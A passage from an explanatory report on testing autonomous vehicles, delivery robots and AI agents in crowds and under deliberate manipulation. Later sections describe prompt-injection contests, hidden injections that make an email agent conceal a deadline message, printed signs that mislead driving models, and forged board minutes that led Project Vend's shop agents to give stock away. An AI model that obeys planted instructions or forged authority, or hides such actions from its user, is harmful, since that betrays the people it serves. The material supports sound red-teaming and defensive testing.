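*Single-file pedestrian dynamics* (2023), a review of models of people walking in line, describes the same dilemma, in which strong repulsion makes walkers step backwards and weak repulsion lets them pass through each other. *On Oscillations in the Social Force Model* (2015) shows that modellers can prevent the swaying by choosing parameters that satisfy certain relations. However, Chraibi (2014), in *Oscillating behavior within the social force model*, analysed a simplified one-dimensional case and found that realistic values lead to collisions, swaying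 or both. Programmers can add rules, such as stopping walkers who would otherwise step backwards, but according to the review, such changes may affect the model's stability.

These errors can distort a robot's test results. A walker who sways in front of the sensors looks like someone who can't decide whether to cross, so the robot may wait because of behaviour it would never meet on a street. Testers should watch a sample of the failures before counting them.

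### Calibrating the crowd

Testers calibrate a model by comparing the density, speed and flow in the simulation with recordings, as *Jamming transitions in force-based models for pedestrian dynamics* (2015) describes. According to the paper, force-based models generally fail to reproduce jams correctly, which matters because crowd tests are likely to end in jams. If the recordings stop at one person per square metre and the test goes up to four, testers can only guess whether the simulation is accurate at the higher densities.

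For the stadium, the team could film the footpath after three matches, fit the model to two of them and try to predict the third. The flow past the exit is density × speed × width. With 0.3 people per square metre walking at 1.34 m/s on a path two metres wide, the flow is 0.8 people per second. This is a loose crowd, with more than three square metres per person.

People also differ in haste and caution. *PopNavShift* (2026) tested robot controllers among synthetic populations with different behaviour. When the researchers changed how they turned personal traits into movement, or changed the pedestrian model, the main pattern held but some controllers swapped places in the ranking. A team choosing between two controllers should therefore test both with more than one pedestrian model.

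### Raising the density

The robotaxi at the car park needs a gap of *t* seconds in the stream of people before it can cross the footpath. If *q* people pass per second, at random and independently of each other, the mean delay in seconds is

(e^(*qt*) − *qt* − 1) / *q*.

The formula follows from the chance that a gap is long enough, which is e^(−*qt*). On average, the car rejects e^(*qt*) − 1 gaps before one is long enough. These gaps last 1/*q* − *t*/(e^(*qt*) − 1) seconds on average, and multiplying the two expressions gives the delay.

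| People per second | Chance of no wait, 6 s gap | Mean delay, 6 s gap | Mean delay, 4 s gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 30% | 5.6 s | 2.1 s |
| 0.4 | 9% | 19 s | 5.9 s |
| 0.6 | 2.7% | 53 s | 13 s |
| 0.8 | 0.8% | 145 s | 25 s |
| 1.0 | 0.25% | 396 s | 50 s |

Increasing the flow of people fivefold, from 0.2 to 1.0 per second, makes the delay about seventy times as long. At 1.0 per second, the car rejects about 400 gaps, most of them shorter than a second. A team that tested only at 0.2 and 0.4 people per second and drew a straight line through the results would expect a delay of about 60 seconds at 1.0.

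If the limit is a mean delay of 60 seconds, the failure threshold is just above 0.6 people per second. At 0.6, however, about one wait in three lasts more than a minute, so a team concerned about a single car blocking a fire engine should set the limit on individual waits. The last column shows that a less cautious car, which needs only a four-second gap, waits an eighth as long in the densest stream, though it also passes closer to people.

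The mean delay depends heavily on the assumption that people arrive independently and at random. Football supporters walk in groups. If an average of one person per second arrives in groups of four abreast, a group passes every four seconds on average, and the mean delay falls from 396 seconds to about 8. Even spacing has the opposite effect. At 0.2 people per second, people pass exactly five seconds apart, so a car that needs a six-second gap never gets across. The recordings should show which pattern is closer to reality.

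The formula also leaves out courtesy. In practice, someone usually stops and waves the car through, and whether the car gets out at all depends on how often that happens.

### The freezing robot

A robot moving among people can get stuck even when there is enough room, which researchers call the freezing robot problem. According to *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018), one cause is that the robot's combined predictions about everyone nearby block every path. Trautman and Krause addressed the problem in a conference paper, *Unfreezing the robot* (2010). *Frozone* (2020) cites that paper and presents a later method for avoiding the problem.

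Suppose the delivery robot needs a gap 80 centimetres wide on a pavement three metres wide. Each person is half a metre wide, and the robot's uncertainty about a person's position grows by 30 centimetres on either side for each second it predicts ahead. Two seconds ahead, each person could be anywhere in a strip 1.7 metres wide. Two people side by side are then enough to cover the whole pavement, so the robot stops.

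Better prediction alone is not enough to keep a robot from freezing in a crowd. Suppose the robot knows exactly where everyone will walk, and four people are coming towards it abreast in a passage three metres wide. They take up two metres, which leaves five gaps of 20 centimetres. If the robot treats their paths as fixed, it has no way through. Real people would move together a little as it approached, leaving a single gap of one metre. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* gives the general argument that even perfect prediction of each person does not solve the problem if the robot has no model of cooperation.

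The choice of simulated crowd therefore affects the result. If the simulated people ignore the robot, it will freeze too early, and developers may work on a problem that is milder on the street. If everyone steps aside, testers may miss the problem altogether. It makes sense to vary the share of people who make room, for example 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%, and to report the failure threshold for each.

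Dense crowds can also make a robot lose track of its position, because the people around it may hide all the landmarks it uses to locate itself, such as the corner of a building. Testers should record the robot's position error as well as its speed, since a robot that stops because it is lost needs a different repair from one that stops because it cannot find a path.

### People who react to the machine

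Some people will get in the way instead of making room. Game theorists call a contest "chicken" if each side does better when the other gives way, but both lose badly if neither does. A pedestrian and a car heading for the same spot are in such a contest.

Suppose a pedestrian saves five seconds by going first and considers being hit as bad as losing ten million seconds, about four months. If human drivers fail to notice one pedestrian in 10,000, he loses 1,000 seconds on average by stepping out, so he waits. If he is sure that a robotaxi will always stop, he has no reason to wait.

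One pedestrian who doesn't stop for the car delays it by a few seconds, but the delay grows much longer when everybody learns to do the same. Suppose 0.8 people per second reach the car park exit and half of them stop for cars. The car has to find a gap among the other 0.4 people per second, and its mean delay is 19 seconds. If nobody stops, the mean delay rises to 145 seconds, although the crowd is no larger.

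The contest over who goes first can also run in steps. As the car and the pedestrian approach each other, each can slow down or carry on, and the risk of a crash grows with every step. Between two humans, this risk usually makes one of them give way. But if the car is certain to give way at the last moment, a pedestrian who knows this can hold out every time. To discourage this, the car might creep forward at walking pace or sound its horn, which would make going first a little unpleasant but not dangerous. Testers should try such changes over repeated runs with simulated pedestrians who learn, because a single run with newcomers would miss the effect. For instance, each pedestrian could become more likely to step out after a car has stopped for him.

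The calculation describes a well-informed and rather selfish pedestrian. It doesn't show how many people behave like that, and many would let a car go first out of politeness.

A person may also stop halfway across, perhaps to look at a phone. *Beyond Isolation* (2026), a benchmark for robot navigation, tested such pauses. Human operators steering the robot waited correctly in 81.8% of cases, while the navigation programs typically either abandoned their target or drove on into the person's space. So testers can't simply reward a robot for continuing to move. It has to wait for someone who has paused and still get past someone who is blocking it on purpose, and the two may look the same in the first few seconds.

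Some people in public places go further than refusing to move. In *Too good to be true* (2024), a small humanoid robot or a human offered gifts to passers-by. Nobody abused the human, but twenty-one people stole cookies from the robot and nine touched it uninvited. Eight of those nine repeatedly pressed its power button. When the robot told them to stop, two left quickly, but most of the others were amused and touched it more until the experimenters stepped in. These counts come from one setting, so they don't establish a general rate of abuse. The reactions suggest that a spoken warning can encourage the behaviour it is meant to prevent, so a team should test such a warning on real people before relying on it.

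The danger is greater with a passenger inside. Barmann (2026), in *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle*, retells a San Francisco man's account of being in a robotaxi run by Waymo when two people attacked it one night in May. For about ten minutes he could neither sound the horn nor get customer service to move the car, while the attackers shattered the windscreen. Prosecutors had already charged one suspect in 2025 over four incidents of vandalism against Waymo cars in the city.

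Testers can stage such an attack with an actor blocking the car and a volunteer in the passenger seat, and measure how long the passenger takes to reach safety. If they recorded only physical contact, a car that touched nobody would get a perfect result even if its passenger remained in danger.

### The fireworks of 4 July 2026

More than 100,000 people went to the San Francisco waterfront for the fireworks on 4 July 2026, according to CBS News' *San Francisco mayor urges state to tighten robotaxi regulations*. Despite advance planning and a geofence, a virtual boundary meant to control where vehicles go, robotaxis stalled in traffic lanes, and city shuttle buses got stuck in the same jam. Some robotaxis ran out of battery power. Tow trucks could not get through the traffic to reach them, and some removals took three to four hours.

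Reports differ on how many cars were involved. Clark (2026), in *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars*, gives around a dozen. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) and KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State* (2026) both put the number in the dozens, and KQED adds that more than 30 were stuck in the only parking area for the show.

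Factors other than the robotaxis also contributed to the congestion. Barmann (2026), in *Uber Is Blaming Waymo For July 4th Traffic Fiasco In SF*, points out that more people came than expected, many of them in their own cars. Uber blamed Waymo, but Uber is a competitor. Waymo told Gazetteer SF, in *Take me Waymo, I’m home*, that unplanned road closures had contributed. Nobody can rerun the evening without robotaxis, so their share of the delay is unknown.

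SFist's *Passenger Films Waymo Driving Through Lit Firework, Another Empty Robotaxi Catches Fire* (2026) relays a report that a line of Waymos waited behind a disabled one instead of driving around it. Human drivers behind them were slow to realise that the line wasn't moving, and overtook the cars one by one. A test with a single robotaxi would find neither problem, so testers need to simulate several, along with human drivers who mistake them for an ordinary queue. People could also create such a cluster on purpose, for example by ordering fifty cars to one dead-end street, and testers should try that too.

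The test also has to last long enough. Suppose a car has 9 kilowatt-hours left and uses 3 kilowatts standing still, for its computers and air conditioning. Its battery runs out after three hours, so a one-hour test would miss the failure. The simulated tow truck should also have to drive through the simulated traffic. If it always arrives after 20 minutes, the test leaves out the traffic delay that was part of what went wrong.

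Waymo answered the criticism by pointing to other big events it had served, including World Cup games and this year's Super Bowl. Those events are evidence in its favour, but they don't show how the cars would cope with a larger crowd. In a letter to the state, Mayor Daniel Lurie asks companies to show they are ready before major events through testing rather than live deployment (Chang, 2026, *Executive Director's Report*). The city kept robotaxis out of a large area for Fleet Week in October, according to KQED's *Thinking of Taking Waymo to Fleet Week?*.

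### What to measure

No single measure covers all of this. The table compares two ways for a car to leave the car park when 0.8 people per second pass on the footpath. The first car waits for a six-second gap, and the second creeps forward until people let it through. The first car's delay comes from the formula, and the other results are assumptions.

| Measure | What testers record | Car waits | Car creeps forward | What the measure can miss |
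|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contact | Every touch, with speed and force | 0 in 50 runs | 1 light touch in 50 runs | A car that never moves gets a perfect score |
| Delay | Time lost by the car and by the people around it | 145 s for the car | 35 s for the car | An average hides the longest waits |
| Blocked exit | Time during which the free width is too small for an ambulance | 130 s | 25 s | Several cars may block an exit that one would leave open |
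| Discomfort | Distance to people, detours and answers to a short questionnaire | 4% uncomfortable | 30% uncomfortable | People who turned back are not there to answer |

The waiting car is better on contact and discomfort but much worse on the other two measures. A single combined score would hide this conflict, because a few points for politeness could offset a blocked ambulance. *NavIsaacLab* (2026), a crowd simulator for testing robots, evaluates safety, efficiency and social compliance. These measures still need a separate limit for blocked exits, since a robot can be safe and polite to everyone near it while an ambulance waits behind it.

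Testers should also break the results down by who is affected. A two-metre detour hardly matters to most walkers, but someone in a wheelchair may have to go back to the last dropped kerb. If only one person in a hundred uses a wheelchair, these longer detours will barely change the average.

### Confirming the results with people

Simulation helps the team choose a few cases worth staging. For the car park, the team might repeat the steps at 0.2 and 0.4 people per second with volunteers, a safety driver in the car and a low speed limit. The team should tell some volunteers to stand in the way or film, and tell the others only to walk to the other side. If the measured delays differ greatly from the predicted ones, the team needs to recalibrate the model before trusting its results for denser crowds.

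Simulation can predict real behaviour quite well in some settings. *NavIsaacLab* reports moving trained programs to real robots without further tuning. In *Beyond Isolation*, a wheeled robot behaved similarly in a real scene and in its digital copy, though the comparison was qualitative. Neither result shows that a failure threshold found in simulation holds for a packed street. *Socially aware navigation for mobile robots* (2025), a survey of robots that learn by trial and error, warns that successful transfers from simulation often rely on simplified crowds. It links real-world failures to sensor noise, people or objects hidden from view, and human behaviour that the simulation left out.

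*PopNavShift* acknowledges such omissions. Its pedestrians are discs that don't walk in groups or use assistive devices such as wheelchairs, and the robot always has their exact positions. The paper also doesn't calibrate the link between traits and movement against measurements of both in the same real people. A tester can fill some of these gaps, for example by tying four discs together as a family or hiding some discs from the robot's sensors.

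Other behaviour is harder to foresee. A man who was stuck in the July jam for two hours told NBC News that people got out of their cars and shouted at the robotaxis because there was no driver. To catch such reactions, the team should film the trials with volunteers and add what it sees to the next simulation. Volunteers who have signed a consent form will probably behave better than supporters after a lost match, so the first public outings should take place in thin crowds, with a member of staff close enough to step in.

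## Testing resistance to deliberate manipulation

A volunteer who blocks a robotaxi as part of a scripted test is a poor substitute for someone who wants it to fail. Companies therefore use red teams, groups that attack a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses before others do.

### Describing the attacker

A claim that a robot resists manipulation means little unless the testers specify the attacker's goal, access, knowledge, number of attempts and ability to adapt. The table does this, using assumed details, for someone who wants to steal from the grocery robot.

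| What to specify | Example |
|---|---|
| Goal | Open the lid without the customer's code |
| Access | Can stand near the robot, speak to it and hold up printed text, but cannot damage it or enter the company's network |
| Knowledge | Has watched deliveries for a week and read the company's help pages |
| Attempts | 20 in one evening |
| Ability to adapt | Changes his approach after each failure and compares notes with two friends |

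The attacker's goal should be something testers can observe, such as an open lid, so that they can agree on whether an attack worked. Testers should also avoid making the attacker too powerful. An attacker who has the operator's password will open the lid on the first try, and the test will show only that the company should protect its passwords.

### How an attacker can reach the system

Attackers can alter the surroundings, for example by leaving an object in a vehicle's path or putting up a sign with false text. If the target is an AI agent, they can plant instructions in an email, web page or document it will read. They can also try to persuade the system or its operators, or deceive them by posing as a customer, a manager or a fire officer. A dishonest employee, or someone who has broken into the remote-assistance channel, can send a vehicle bad guidance that looks routine.

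People can manipulate a system without using any of these four routes. For example, Fortune (2026) reports that a San Francisco prankster ordered fifty Waymo cars to one street. Each order could look normal on its own.

Whatever the method of manipulation, testers should pair false signals with genuine ones. A robotaxi that ignored every sign and hand signal would pass every test with an impostor, but it would also ignore a real firefighter. Testers should match each run in which an actor in a borrowed uniform waves the car into a closed street with one in which a real officer waves it out, and report both results.

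### From one attempt to two hundred

Suppose each attempt to manipulate a system succeeds with probability 0.01, independently of the others. One attempt fails with probability 0.99, and all of 200 attempts fail with probability 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 0.13. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87.

A company could truthfully advertise that its system blocks 99% of attacks. At that rate, an attacker has an even chance of getting through within 69 independent attempts, and a patient one would probably succeed. How much that matters depends on the harm. In one successful attack, a shop might lose a bag of crisps, or a hospital might lose the records of all its patients.

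The formula also shows why limits on attempts help. If the company blocks an account after five failures, the attacker's chance of success falls to about 5%, at least until he opens another account.

Real attempts are rarely independent. Suppose half of a system's tasks are vulnerable, with a 2% chance of success per attempt, and the other half are immune. The average success rate is 1% per attempt. An attacker who makes 200 attempts on one randomly chosen task has a 49% chance of succeeding at least once. If the attacker can find out which tasks are vulnerable and makes all 200 attempts on one of them, the chance rises to 98%.

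An adaptive attacker also improves his methods. If his chance of success starts at 1% per attempt and rises by a tenth of a percentage point after each failure, he has an 83% chance of succeeding within 50 attempts, compared with 39% if he didn't learn.

Attempts to manipulate a fleet can also be linked because the robots are identical. If 200 of them pass the same misleading sign, it may fool all of them or none. If the chance of fooling all 200 is 1%, the sign fools two robots on average, the same as if each robot had an independent 1% chance of being fooled. But a fleet operator can cope with two stranded robots much more easily than with 200.

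### Contests with planted instructions

In spring 2025, the security firm Gray Swan ran a month-long public contest in attacking AI agents. The UK government's AI Security Institute and several AI companies sponsored the contest, which had $171,800 in prizes. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) reports that almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 language models, without knowing which model they were attacking. The contest had 44 scenarios with simulated tools. In one, the agent was a medical clerk with access to 100 patients' records, and contestants had to make it reveal another person's file. An automated judge decided whether each attack had worked, and experts heard appeals.

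Contestants broke every model on every target behaviour, and more than 62,000 of their attempts succeeded. That is about 3.4% of attempts, but the paper gives an overall success rate of 12.7% because it divides by user sessions, each of which could include several attempts. Anyone comparing success rates from two tests should check what each one divides by.

Planted instructions worked in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly into the chat. For prohibited actions, the rates were 36.8% and 4.2%. A tester who only types attacks into the chat would therefore miss the more dangerous route.

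Zou and colleagues then replayed 4,700 of the successful attacks against 19 models. With one attack per behaviour, models broke their rules on 20% to 60% of the behaviours, and with 10 to 100 attacks, most models did so on nearly all of them. The rates would be lower for unselected attacks, since these had all worked at least once before. Attacks also transferred between models, especially those from the same developer. If a company uses one model to supervise a closely related one, the same attack may therefore defeat both, a common-cause failure.

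*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later contest in which attacks also had to stay hidden from the user. For example, an attacker had to make an agent sorting emails mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. The summary would look normal, so the user would have no reason to check the inbox. In most scenarios, one judge checked the agent's action and another checked its final message.

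Each contestant controlled one piece of text, saw the conversation leading up to it and knew which action they had to make the agent take, but could not respond to anything the agent did. In total, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 of those attempts succeeded. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Contestants still succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios.

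The number of successful attacks is a poor measure of how many different weaknesses a system has. Dziemian and colleagues removed exact copies, but one group of 63 nearly identical attacks still worked in 21 scenarios and against nine models. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, warns that a larger set of successful attacks may only be the same attack repeated, and reports that training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack. Testers should group successes by cause before counting them, as with the 300 simulated runs that all had the same long queue.

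### Laboratory results in 2026

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, publishes attack success rates for different numbers of attempts. According to figures quoted in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026), attacks on Claude Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% within 15. The rates for its predecessor, Opus 4.8, were 0.5% and 5.5%. Among other developers' models, Muse Spark had the lowest rate within 15 attempts, at 16.5%, and GPT-5.6 Sol had 20.0%.

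The table compares these results with the predictions of the formula for independent attempts. The Opus 4.5 figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The Opus 4.6 figures come from VentureBeat and are for the model operating a graphical interface without extra safeguards.

| Model | One attempt | Later attempts, reported | Later attempts, if independent |
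|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% within 10 | 38% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% within 100 | 99% |
| Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 | over 99.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 | 7.2% |
| Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 | 3.0% |

Only Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 were given the same test, so the table does not measure progress across all four. In every row, the reported figure is below the prediction, probably because attacks almost always fail in some scenarios and quickly succeed in others, as in the example with the vulnerable and immune tasks. Testers should therefore publish results for each scenario as well as the average.

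The setting matters at least as much. VentureBeat reports that the attacks on Opus 4.6 never succeeded in a constrained coding environment, even with 200 attempts. With the graphical interface and safeguards on, they succeeded 57.1% of the time by the 200th attempt. A company that read only the coding result would underestimate how vulnerable an agent is when it clicks through web pages.

Opus 5 looks much stronger there. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attack on its browser agent in 129 test scenarios. But if 1% of all possible scenarios were vulnerable, a random set of 129 would miss them about 27% of the time. According to TechFeed, the test with 15 attempts draws on 1,130 attack patterns known to work widely, so it shows less about an attacker who spends a week writing a new attack for one particular agent.

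### A printed sign and a small robot car

Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, tested whether printed text could mislead a small robot car. The car's camera images went to a language model, which output a command to continue or stop. They parked a second car in its way, so the correct response was to stop, and placed a printed sign on or beside the second car. They assumed an attacker who could not tamper with the robot or its software but knew the model's instructions and could test signs on the model beforehand.

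OpenAI's GPT-4o gave the wrong command to continue in 4.3% of cases without a sign, 87.8% with the sign on the other car and 92.5% with the sign beside it. The corresponding rates for InternVL, an openly available model, were 17.4%, 54.3% and 42.1%. In one case, GPT-4o's explanation mentioned the danger of a collision but still recommended driving on because of the sign.

Simple handheld signs often failed in the team's earlier trials with a driving model. The successful ones came from a search that adjusted both the words and their appearance. So a tester learns very little from holding up one homemade sign and seeing the robot stop.

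An attack's success also depends on what the attacker knows about the camera's view. In a simulated drone landing, signs tuned to one picture worked 84% of the time on that picture but only 48% of the time on new ones. Signs tuned to a range of pictures worked 73% of the time on those pictures and 71% on new ones. An attacker who can only guess where the drone will be would do better with signs tuned to a range of pictures, so a test that gives the attacker a single known view may miss the more practical attack.

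Burbano and colleagues measured the robot-car rates on photographs, so the rates reflect wrong commands, not crashes. Both models are also fairly old and had no special training in driving, and the study does not show that a commercial robotaxi would obey such a sign. The drone test, however, simulated the whole landing. A sign diverted the drone to a debris-covered roof in 92% of runs, while without the sign it always landed on the clear roof.

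### Bad guidance at Zoox

A Zoox robotaxi can ask for remote assistance when it meets something unclear, such as a possible building site, and the operator may suggest points to drive through. *Adversarial Fuzzer for Teleoperation Commands* (Hu, Gupta and de Nicola, 2025), presented at the Black Hat security conference, describes a test of what happens when the operator's advice is bad.

In *Scenario Fuzzer*, Hu, de Nicola and colleagues set out to test robustness to malicious commands. They began with more than 300 traffic situations and left the roads and the other vehicles as they were. A program then altered the guidance by moving the suggested points, changing when the car should start to reverse or shifting where it should stop. It used the result of each simulated run to choose the next alteration. An honest operator could also send some of these commands by mistake.

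More than 50,000 altered versions produced three collisions that the team considered valid. In its presentation, the team showed cases of a car leaving a parking space, one reversing into a junction and one turning right among other vehicles. It also showed an improved version of the system.

The figure of three in 50,000 suggests that the car's own checks stop most bad advice from causing a crash. As with other searches for failures, though, it is not a crash rate, and the collisions happened only in simulation, on outdated software. An unsigned summary, Conference Intel's *Evaluating Autonomous Vehicle Resilience*, attributes collisions to a bug in the software that predicts how other road users will move. If that is right, the bad guidance exposed a fault that might also have appeared in ordinary traffic.

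The test starts after someone has sent the harmful command, so it does not measure how hard it would be to get into the channel. According to SecureWorld's *Waymo Robotaxi 'Guidance' Operators Raise Security, Safety Concerns* (2026), Waymo's safety chief told a US Senate hearing in February 2026 that remote workers, some in the Philippines, sometimes help its cars. He also assured the senators that nobody could connect to a car and drive it remotely. Red Sky Alliance's *Who is Driving a Waymo Robotaxi?* points out that this assurance does not settle whether someone could tamper with the workers' guidance.

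An attacker could send the cars down the wrong street without breaking into the system, by phoning the support desk, posing as a police officer and persuading an operator to redirect them. Testers should stage such calls too, and include several cars, since one deceived operator could misdirect all of them within minutes.

### Project Vend: one shopkeeper, many customers

Anthropic's Project Vend shows how persuasion can affect an autonomous system over several months. In 2025, Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs opened a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office and put a Claude model, nicknamed Claudius, in charge. Willison, in *Project Vend*, quotes its instructions to make a profit and the warning that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. Claudius could search the web, set prices and talk to customers on the office chat. In the first phase it lost money, partly because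 employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes well below cost.

In the second phase of *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic introduced newer models, better tools and a second agent that acted as chief executive, but deliberately added no new defences against manipulation. Discounts fell by about 80% and free items by half. However, the chief executive approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment as it refused, and it tripled the number of refunds. Making Claudius check prices and delivery times before answering customers seems to have helped more than adding the chief executive. Anthropic notes that the two agents ran on the same model and shared many blind spots, so the supervisor was a weak safeguard.

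Claudius became better at dealing with honest customers but still believed dishonest ones. During a vote on the chief executive's name, an employee claimed, without evidence, that his whole part of the organisation had voted for one suggestion. Claudius believed him and eventually announced that a staff member called Mihir was the actual head of the business. The experimenters had to step in.

After some months, Anthropic's staff lost interest in tricking the shop. The resulting drop in successful attempts would look like an improvement in security on a chart, so testers should record all attempts as well as successes. Anthropic then took the experiment to the newsroom of the *Wall Street Journal*, where the reporters were new to it.

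Joanna Stern of the *Journal* describes the trial in an article republished by To Vima. The first version, running on the older Claude Sonnet 3.7, followed its rules while only a few people used the chat. Then nearly 70 journalists joined. One reporter spent hours persuading Claudius, in more than 140 messages, to give everything away for a day. After another cited an invented company rule and told it to stop charging, it cut all prices to zero. The shop also bought a PlayStation 5 and gave it away, and was soon more than $1,000 in debt.

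The second version had the newer Sonnet 4.5 and the chief executive. At first it refused discounts and special orders. The reporter who had written the 140 messages then came back with a forged company document and fake board minutes, which suspended the chief executive's powers and ordered a halt to all sales for profit. After the two agents discussed the decision, the chief executive accepted it and everything was free again.

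The reporter could keep trying for as long as she liked, learning from each refusal and changing her approach. Her forgery worked because it changed who appeared to be in charge, so she no longer had to persuade the agents that free snacks were good business. A follow-up test could give the agents a way to confirm such decisions with a named person outside the chat, then record whether they use it.

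Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that Claudius lost track of its goals as conversation history filled its working memory. If so, a ten-minute test would have missed the failure. Anthropic also said that the model had fewer guardrails than its public products, so the result may not apply to those. The model and the supervision changed together, so the trial cannot show which change made the second version hold out at first.

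### A market without people

Microsoft researchers built a much more controlled test, *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), which simulated markets where some agents shop for customers and others sell for businesses. The smaller market had 33 customers and 99 businesses, and the larger had 100 customers and 300 businesses. A customer might want certain dishes from a restaurant with live music. An order that met every requirement was worth a fixed amount minus its price. If an order missed any requirement, it was worth nothing, but the customer still paid for it.

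To test manipulation, the researchers compared an honest business description with versions that each used one of five tactics: fake credentials, invented popularity, scare stories about competitors, mild planted instructions, and aggressive planted instructions. They ran each experiment five times and counted the payments that went to the manipulative business. They could attribute a difference to the tactic by comparing these payments with those under the honest description, which was not possible in the newsroom.

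The tactics had almost no effect on Sonnet 4.5. GPT-4o and two smaller models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, did much worse, and planted instructions often redirected all their payments to the manipulative business.

Sonnet 4.5 was also the model in the newsroom's second shop, where the forged minutes worked. The results probably differed partly because a business description in the simulation stays the same after it fails, while the reporter changed her approach. But Claudius was also a seller rather than a buyer, had worked for days and had fewer guardrails. Researchers could separate these causes by adding a persistent human to the simulated market. Bansal and colleagues acknowledge that their agents did not learn from earlier requests and outcomes, and say the simulator could later test coordinated attacks.

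The agents in the simulation also had a weakness that sellers could exploit without deception. Depending on the model and the market, agents accepted the first offer they received between 60% and 100% of the time, which gave the fastest seller a 10- to 30-fold advantage. A business with poor food could therefore beat its competitors by replying quickly. Project Vend could not have revealed this because it had only one shop. It makes sense to use simulations to compare models and tactics, and to have real people try to manipulate the system to find tactics the testers had not thought of.

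### Do red teams resemble real attackers?

Red teams may not be representative of real attackers. The contestants had prizes to win and knew more about each agent than most criminals would. Claudius's customers were AI company staff and journalists, who risked nothing by cheating it. Ordinary customers may be less likely to forge board minutes to get free snacks.

This is a good reason not to use the success rates as forecasts. Dziemian and colleagues say that their results do not measure how often attacks happen in the real world, and call them an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are within a single turn. The rates may not be an upper bound, because they average over many weak attempts and a skilled attacker might do better.

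The failures are still real despite this objection. The single case in the newsroom is enough to prove that the agents would accept forged authority. A trick that took an unusual person to invent also may not stay rare, since she can tell others how it works.

To estimate frequency, a company needs other evidence, such as its own incident records. Surveys of real attacks help only a little. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path* reports on a study by Ox Security, a security vendor, of about 542,000 open-source software components between July and October 2026. Planted instructions or similar manipulation appeared in 22% of the programs connecting AI agents to tools that Ox Security had flagged as suspicious. This shows that attackers use the method outside contests, but not how common it is among all such programs or how often an agent obeyed.

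Even without knowing the frequency, a company can decide what to fix first by comparing the effort an attack takes with the harm it does. Persuading Claudius to hold a free day took hours, while the invented rule was far simpler and also cut prices to zero. The owner of an office snack shop might tolerate either. If an agent managing medical records accepted an invented rule as readily, its owner should fix that before anyone uses the agent.

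Red teams can also be unrepresentative because they never try some kinds of attack. The journalists had no reason to hold up printed signs, and the contestants aimed only at targets the organisers had chosen. A red team that finds nothing should therefore report who took part, which routes they tried, how many attempts they made and how long they kept going.

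## Testing whether false information is acted on and spread

A red team deliberately tries to make a system misbehave, but false information can do the same without anyone targeting it. If a resident mistakenly reports that a street is closed, for example, a robotaxi company's software may send every car round it. *Protecting infrastructure performance from disinformation attacks* uses "disinformation" to cover rumours and factual errors as well as deliberate deception. The sender's motive makes little difference to a test, because the software receives the same words either way.

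In the main example, a company with 40 robotaxis receives a false report that Mill Lane is closed. The example's details and figures are assumed.

### Acceptance, action and spread

Testers should measure separately whether the system accepts the claim, whether it acts on it, and whether its actions or output spread it. The company's system accepts the claim if its map marks Mill Lane as closed, acts on it if the cars avoid the street, and spreads it if it tells passengers about the closure or sends it to another company's map.

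A system can accept a false claim, act on it or spread it without doing the other two. A cautious car may avoid Mill Lane while the map still lists the report as unconfirmed. The map may mark the street as closed at three in the morning, when no car needs to use it. The company's chatbot can spread the claim without accepting it by telling a passenger that "there are reports" of a closure, and the passenger may then repeat the closure as fact. The cars can also spread the claim if other drivers see them turn off before Mill Lane and follow them.

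Testers can read the map's record directly. A language model has no such record, so testers can copy its conversation and ask the copy whether the street is open. Asking the original might prompt it to check the claim, which would change the rest of the run.

The table shows results from 100 runs of each kind.

| What testers observe | No report | False report | True report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map marks the street as closed | 0 | 30 | 85 |
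| Cars avoid the street | 6 | 48 | 90 |
| Someone outside the company receives the claim | 0 | 22 | 70 |

Ordinary traffic led cars to avoid Mill Lane in six runs without any report, so the false report probably accounts for about 42 of the 48 detours. A team that looked only at the map would have missed at least 18 runs with detours. The last column would show if a company simply ignored all residents.

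### Following a claim through the system

The test needs a closed environment, with copies of the map, the message channels, the chatbot and the dispatch software, and no connection to the internet or to cars in service. The false claim should also be harmless if it leaks out of the test, so it refers to Mill Lane, which exists only on the test map. A distinctive detail, such as a lorry that has spilled melons, helps testers recognise the claim after a program has reworded it.

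When a false report is about an invented street, the system has no other information that could contradict it. Some runs should therefore use a copy of a busy real street, with normal traffic data that the system could check.

The testers vary the source of the claim, from an anonymous message to the city's official feed, and how many times the system receives it. They should begin by changing one of these at a time.

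*How weaponizing disinformation can bring down a city's power grid* (Raman, AlShebli and colleagues, 2020) uses two standard models of how repeated messages persuade people. In the independent cascade model, each message has an independent chance of persuading the recipient. If that chance is 0.2, three messages persuade the recipient with probability 1 − 0.8³, or 49%, and ten with probability 89%. In the linear threshold model, the recipient changes their mind only after a certain number of people have told them. A map that requires three reports before it marks a street as closed works this way. It ignores two false reports, but anyone with three accounts can make it show an open street as closed.

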